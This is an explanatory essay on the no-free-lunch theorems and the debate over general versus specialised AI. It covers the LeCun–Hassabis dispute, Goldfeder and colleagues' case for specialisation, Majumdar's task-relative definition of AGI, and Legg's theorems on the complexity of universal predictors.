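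Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had defined universal intelligence in 2007 as performing well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and that such a system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed how remarkable it is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering were able to invent chess.

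Hassabis's claim is true of computers but not of any one learner. A computer can run any program someone gives it. Finding the right program from examples is harder, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable learner can do it for every computable pattern, even with unlimited time. But Hassabis doesn't need such a strong claim, because broad competence in our own world doesn't require learning every computable pattern.

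The two men disagreed less about the AI of the time. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both said that existing language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Their judgement was about one kind of model, so no theorem about all possible learners could establish it.

### The argument for specialists

LeCun and three co-authors soon published a longer version of his case, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and then restate it in terms of energy. A system that uses its limited energy to learn a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share shrinks towards zero.

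This argument is separate from the theorems, which apply even to learners with unlimited energy. It also depends on the premise that effort on one task doesn't help with the others.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours for training. A specialist gets all 1,000 hours on one task, while a generalist that has to learn 100 tasks with nothing in common gets only ten hours on each. But if 900 hours of general training would help with every task, the developer can split the remaining 100 hours evenly among the tasks, and the generalist gets 901 useful hours for each. The specialist still has an advantage, but it is small and hardly grows as the number of tasks increases.

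Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but add that it can hurt when they compete for room in the network. Their best example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could predict those shapes as well, unless it had specialised parts. Other evidence favours generalists. GPT-6 Astra, which solved some open Erdős conjectures, is a general-purpose model that also scored well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

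The paper doesn't predict a ceiling, whichever approach wins. It proposes a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. It suggests measuring this by how quickly the AI picks up new skills. The paper also accepts Sutton's bitter lesson. It predicts that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, though the system itself will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

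The no-free-lunch theorems apply to the proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues as much as to AGI. A system that quickly learns any useful task needs a bias that suits all useful tasks, which exists only if those tasks have something in common. Goldfeder and colleagues say that fast learning requires strong assumptions about the world, but they don't specify which tasks count as useful. Their forecast therefore depends on much the same premise as the forecasts of people who believe in AGI.

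### General relative to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, accepts that AI can be general, but only relative to a stated set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a way of scoring them, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. One of his requirements is that

P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail. A system can meet this requirement for the tasks that office workers do and miss it for those that plumbers do. On this definition, a forecast that AGI will arrive in a certain year has no precise meaning unless the forecaster names the tasks.

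Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a general system stop being general, but his proof doesn't show this. He replaces part of the mix with tasks the system fails, which is guaranteed to disqualify the system only if that part is larger than δ, the share of tasks a general system may fail. Suppose δ is 5% and a system currently fails 1% of tasks. If 2% of the mix changes to tasks it can't do, it fails about 3% and still counts as general. Disqualifying it takes a change of just over 4%.

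Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is general. He concludes that an AI can't safely improve itself by a process that depends on certifying its own generality. But self-improvement doesn't require that certification. A company, or an AI, can test two versions on 10,000 tasks and keep the one that does better, though this may occasionally mean keeping the worse version. Majumdar writes that his framework is not an argument against progress in AI.

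### Three conclusions and their premises

People draw three conclusions of very different strength from the theorems, and the stronger two need premises that the theorems don't contain.

| Conclusion | Extra premise | Support for the premise |
|---|---|---|
| No learner is best at everything | None, if "everything" covers all logically possible problems | Not needed |
| No learner can be good at everything people care about | The tasks people care about conflict with each other, as the set of all possible tasks does | Weak, because real tasks share patterns and learners can usually tell them apart |
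| AI will stop at a certain level | All future learners will share a weakness that keeps them below that level | None from the theorems |

The learning theorem directly implies that no learner is best at everything, and this applies to people and pocket calculators as much as to neural networks.

The claim that no learner can be good at everything people care about holds only if some of those tasks conflict. In the set of all possible problems, every problem has an opposite, for which the same evidence should lead to the opposite answer. Real tasks rarely come in such pairs, and when they do, the learner usually has enough information to tell them apart. For example, a good move in losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of their pieces, is often terrible in ordinary chess, but a player who knows which game they are playing can be good at both.

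A conflict remains when the available data doesn't distinguish the cases. If two patients have identical medical records and only one will have a heart attack, no doctor or machine can predict both outcomes correctly from the records. A new blood test might distinguish the patients, but a better learner can't do so from the same records.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay on a discussion forum, considers the theorems uninteresting on the grounds that people need intelligence that works in almost all environments, not in all. That requirement is still too strong, since almost all possible environments are patternless and people need intelligence only for the environments they actually meet. The essay then raises the possibility of a stronger theorem showing that intelligence is very hard to generalise. Such a theorem could supply the missing premise, but the essay does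 not claim that it holds.

According to the worst-case theorem, every learner fails at some task. The claim that AI will stop at a certain level requires a single task at which every learner fails. The theorem doesn't imply this, just as every chess player may have lost to somebody without anybody having beaten every player. It even guarantees that some other learner perfectly does the task at which the first one fails. So when a model fails at something important, its developers can look for a successor with different weaknesses, preferably at unimportant tasks.

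To show that there is a ceiling, someone would therefore have to find a weakness shared by every system people could build. Missing information or physical limits on computation could be such a weakness, but showing this would require evidence about the world, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't provide.

### Would the argument rule out human intelligence?

The learning theorem covers any procedure for making guesses, including a brain. Averaged over all possible target functions, a person, a chimpanzee and a tossed coin all have 50% accuracy on unseen labels. Yet only people have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky therefore asks why an argument against superhuman AI wouldn't also imply that people can't greatly outperform chimpanzees. If the theorems held every learner near one level of ability, they would have held people there too.

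LeCun can consistently reply that people aren't general either, but that doesn't help anyone use the theorems to predict a plateau. If "general" means universal, people have developed science without being general. If it means having a wide range of useful abilities, people are general, so the theorems must allow it.

In chess, AI progress didn't stop at the human level. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is weak compared with modern programs, and they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. The best human performance at a task shows what brains can do after a lifetime of practice, which can be far below what is possible.

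### Many specialists in one system

Since specialists have an advantage, a developer might put many of them in one system and let it choose among them. In the coin-toss example, a combined predictor could give half its starting weight to Laplace's rule and half to the rule that heads and tails alternate, starting with heads. On the alternating sequence, its total loss would be one bit, compared with 1,005 for Laplace's rule alone. On the other three sequences, it would lose one bit more than Laplace's rule.

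This is a smaller-scale version of the guarantee behind Solomonoff induction. With equal starting weights, a system of k specialists loses at most log₂ k bits more than the best of them. Combining a thousand specialists adds up to 10 bits of loss, and a million adds up to 20. The loss is small because the data soon shows which specialist predicts best.

The theorems still apply to the combined system, because it is itself a single learner. Its average performance, with all possible problems weighted equally, is the same as any other learner's. But it can be good at many different things if it contains a suitable specialist for each, which answers the practical objection that one system can't be.

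Some large language models already work in a similar way. For each token, a small routing network selects a few groups of weights, so the model can store a great deal without using all of it at every step. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such designs as a concession to specialisation, because their breadth comes from specialised parts. A supporter of general AI could describe the same model as one system that does many things well.

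The harder case is a new task for which the system has no specialist. The system then has to learn the task, and a larger collection of existing skills helps only to the extent that the new task resembles the old ones.

### What a finite learner can't do

A finite learner is still limited by the information it has and the time it has to compute. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even classical planning problems become intractable in the worst case. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to go through them all, and each extra step would make the search ten times longer.

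The size of the learner's own program sets another limit. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) studies this limit in a setting where a program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A second program, the predictor, is given the sequence so far and predicts the next symbol. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

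Legg proved that if a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then

complexity of the predictor > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor.

The proof uses Putnam's trick of running a predictor and always producing the opposite of its guess. The program that does this consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the resulting sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. The predictor gets every symbol of that sequence wrong, so it can't learn all sequences of complexity up to 1,050 bits. By the same reasoning, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must take more than 9,950 bits.

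### Why the limit can rise

Legg also proved that predictors can come close to this limit. For any n, there is a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. For n = 10,000, that is about 10,030 bits plus the constant.

Legg's predictor runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and looks for ones that match the data so far. As with Solomonoff induction, the difficulty is that some programs stop producing symbols without warning. The predictor gets around this by storing the number of programs that never stop producing symbols. Once that many programs have produced enough symbols, it can stop waiting for the others. The stored number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length.

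Every fixed predictor therefore has a limit, but no single limit applies to all predictors. If n rises by 1,000 bits, a predictor needs to be only about 1,000 bits longer. If one predictor always guesses a sequence wrong, a slightly longer one can predict that sequence by running the first and reversing its guesses. The theorem limits what a fixed model can do, but AI progress consists largely of replacing models with different ones.

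### How much this matters for real systems

Legg's limit applies to learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even one that begins with a million random symbols.

The sequences that require a long predictor are also very slow to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, always produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. If this predictor can't learn a sequence, then any program that produces the sequence must take at least 2ⁿ steps on infinitely many symbols. At the 100th symbol, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps per second, so nobody could ever collect much data of this kind.

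This doesn't mean that real AI systems could learn everything else. Legg's short predictor is useless in practice, since it could need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make a single guess after 100 symbols. Real learners run out of computing time long before the length of their programs limits them. Legg notes that his theorem still holds when complexity includes computing time. A model with a fixed amount of time per guess will therefore fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate than the model takes to guess. An opponent with a copy of the model could generate such a sequence and win every round of a guessing game against the model.

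Making a system larger raises the limit on what it could learn, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn more. Suppose a predictor takes its first million guesses from a table of random bits and then always answers 0. The shortest program for it is about a million bits long, yet it learns the same sequences as a predictor that answers 0 from the start. Among real language models, Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher.

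A network with more weights isn't necessarily more complex in Legg's sense. AlphaGo Zero's network had millions of weights, but anyone with its training program and the starting values for its random choices could in principle reproduce them all. By that measure, the trained network is no more complex than the short program and starting values that produced it, yet with enough computation to run the training, it beat every earlier Go program.

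Some predictors can learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity. But Legg's last theorem shows that beyond a certain level, which he puts at around 1,000 bits under reasonable assumptions, no one can prove that any particular predictor does this. If someone could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor it was about. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because predictors this general have no short description. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, which is already how AI companies develop language models.
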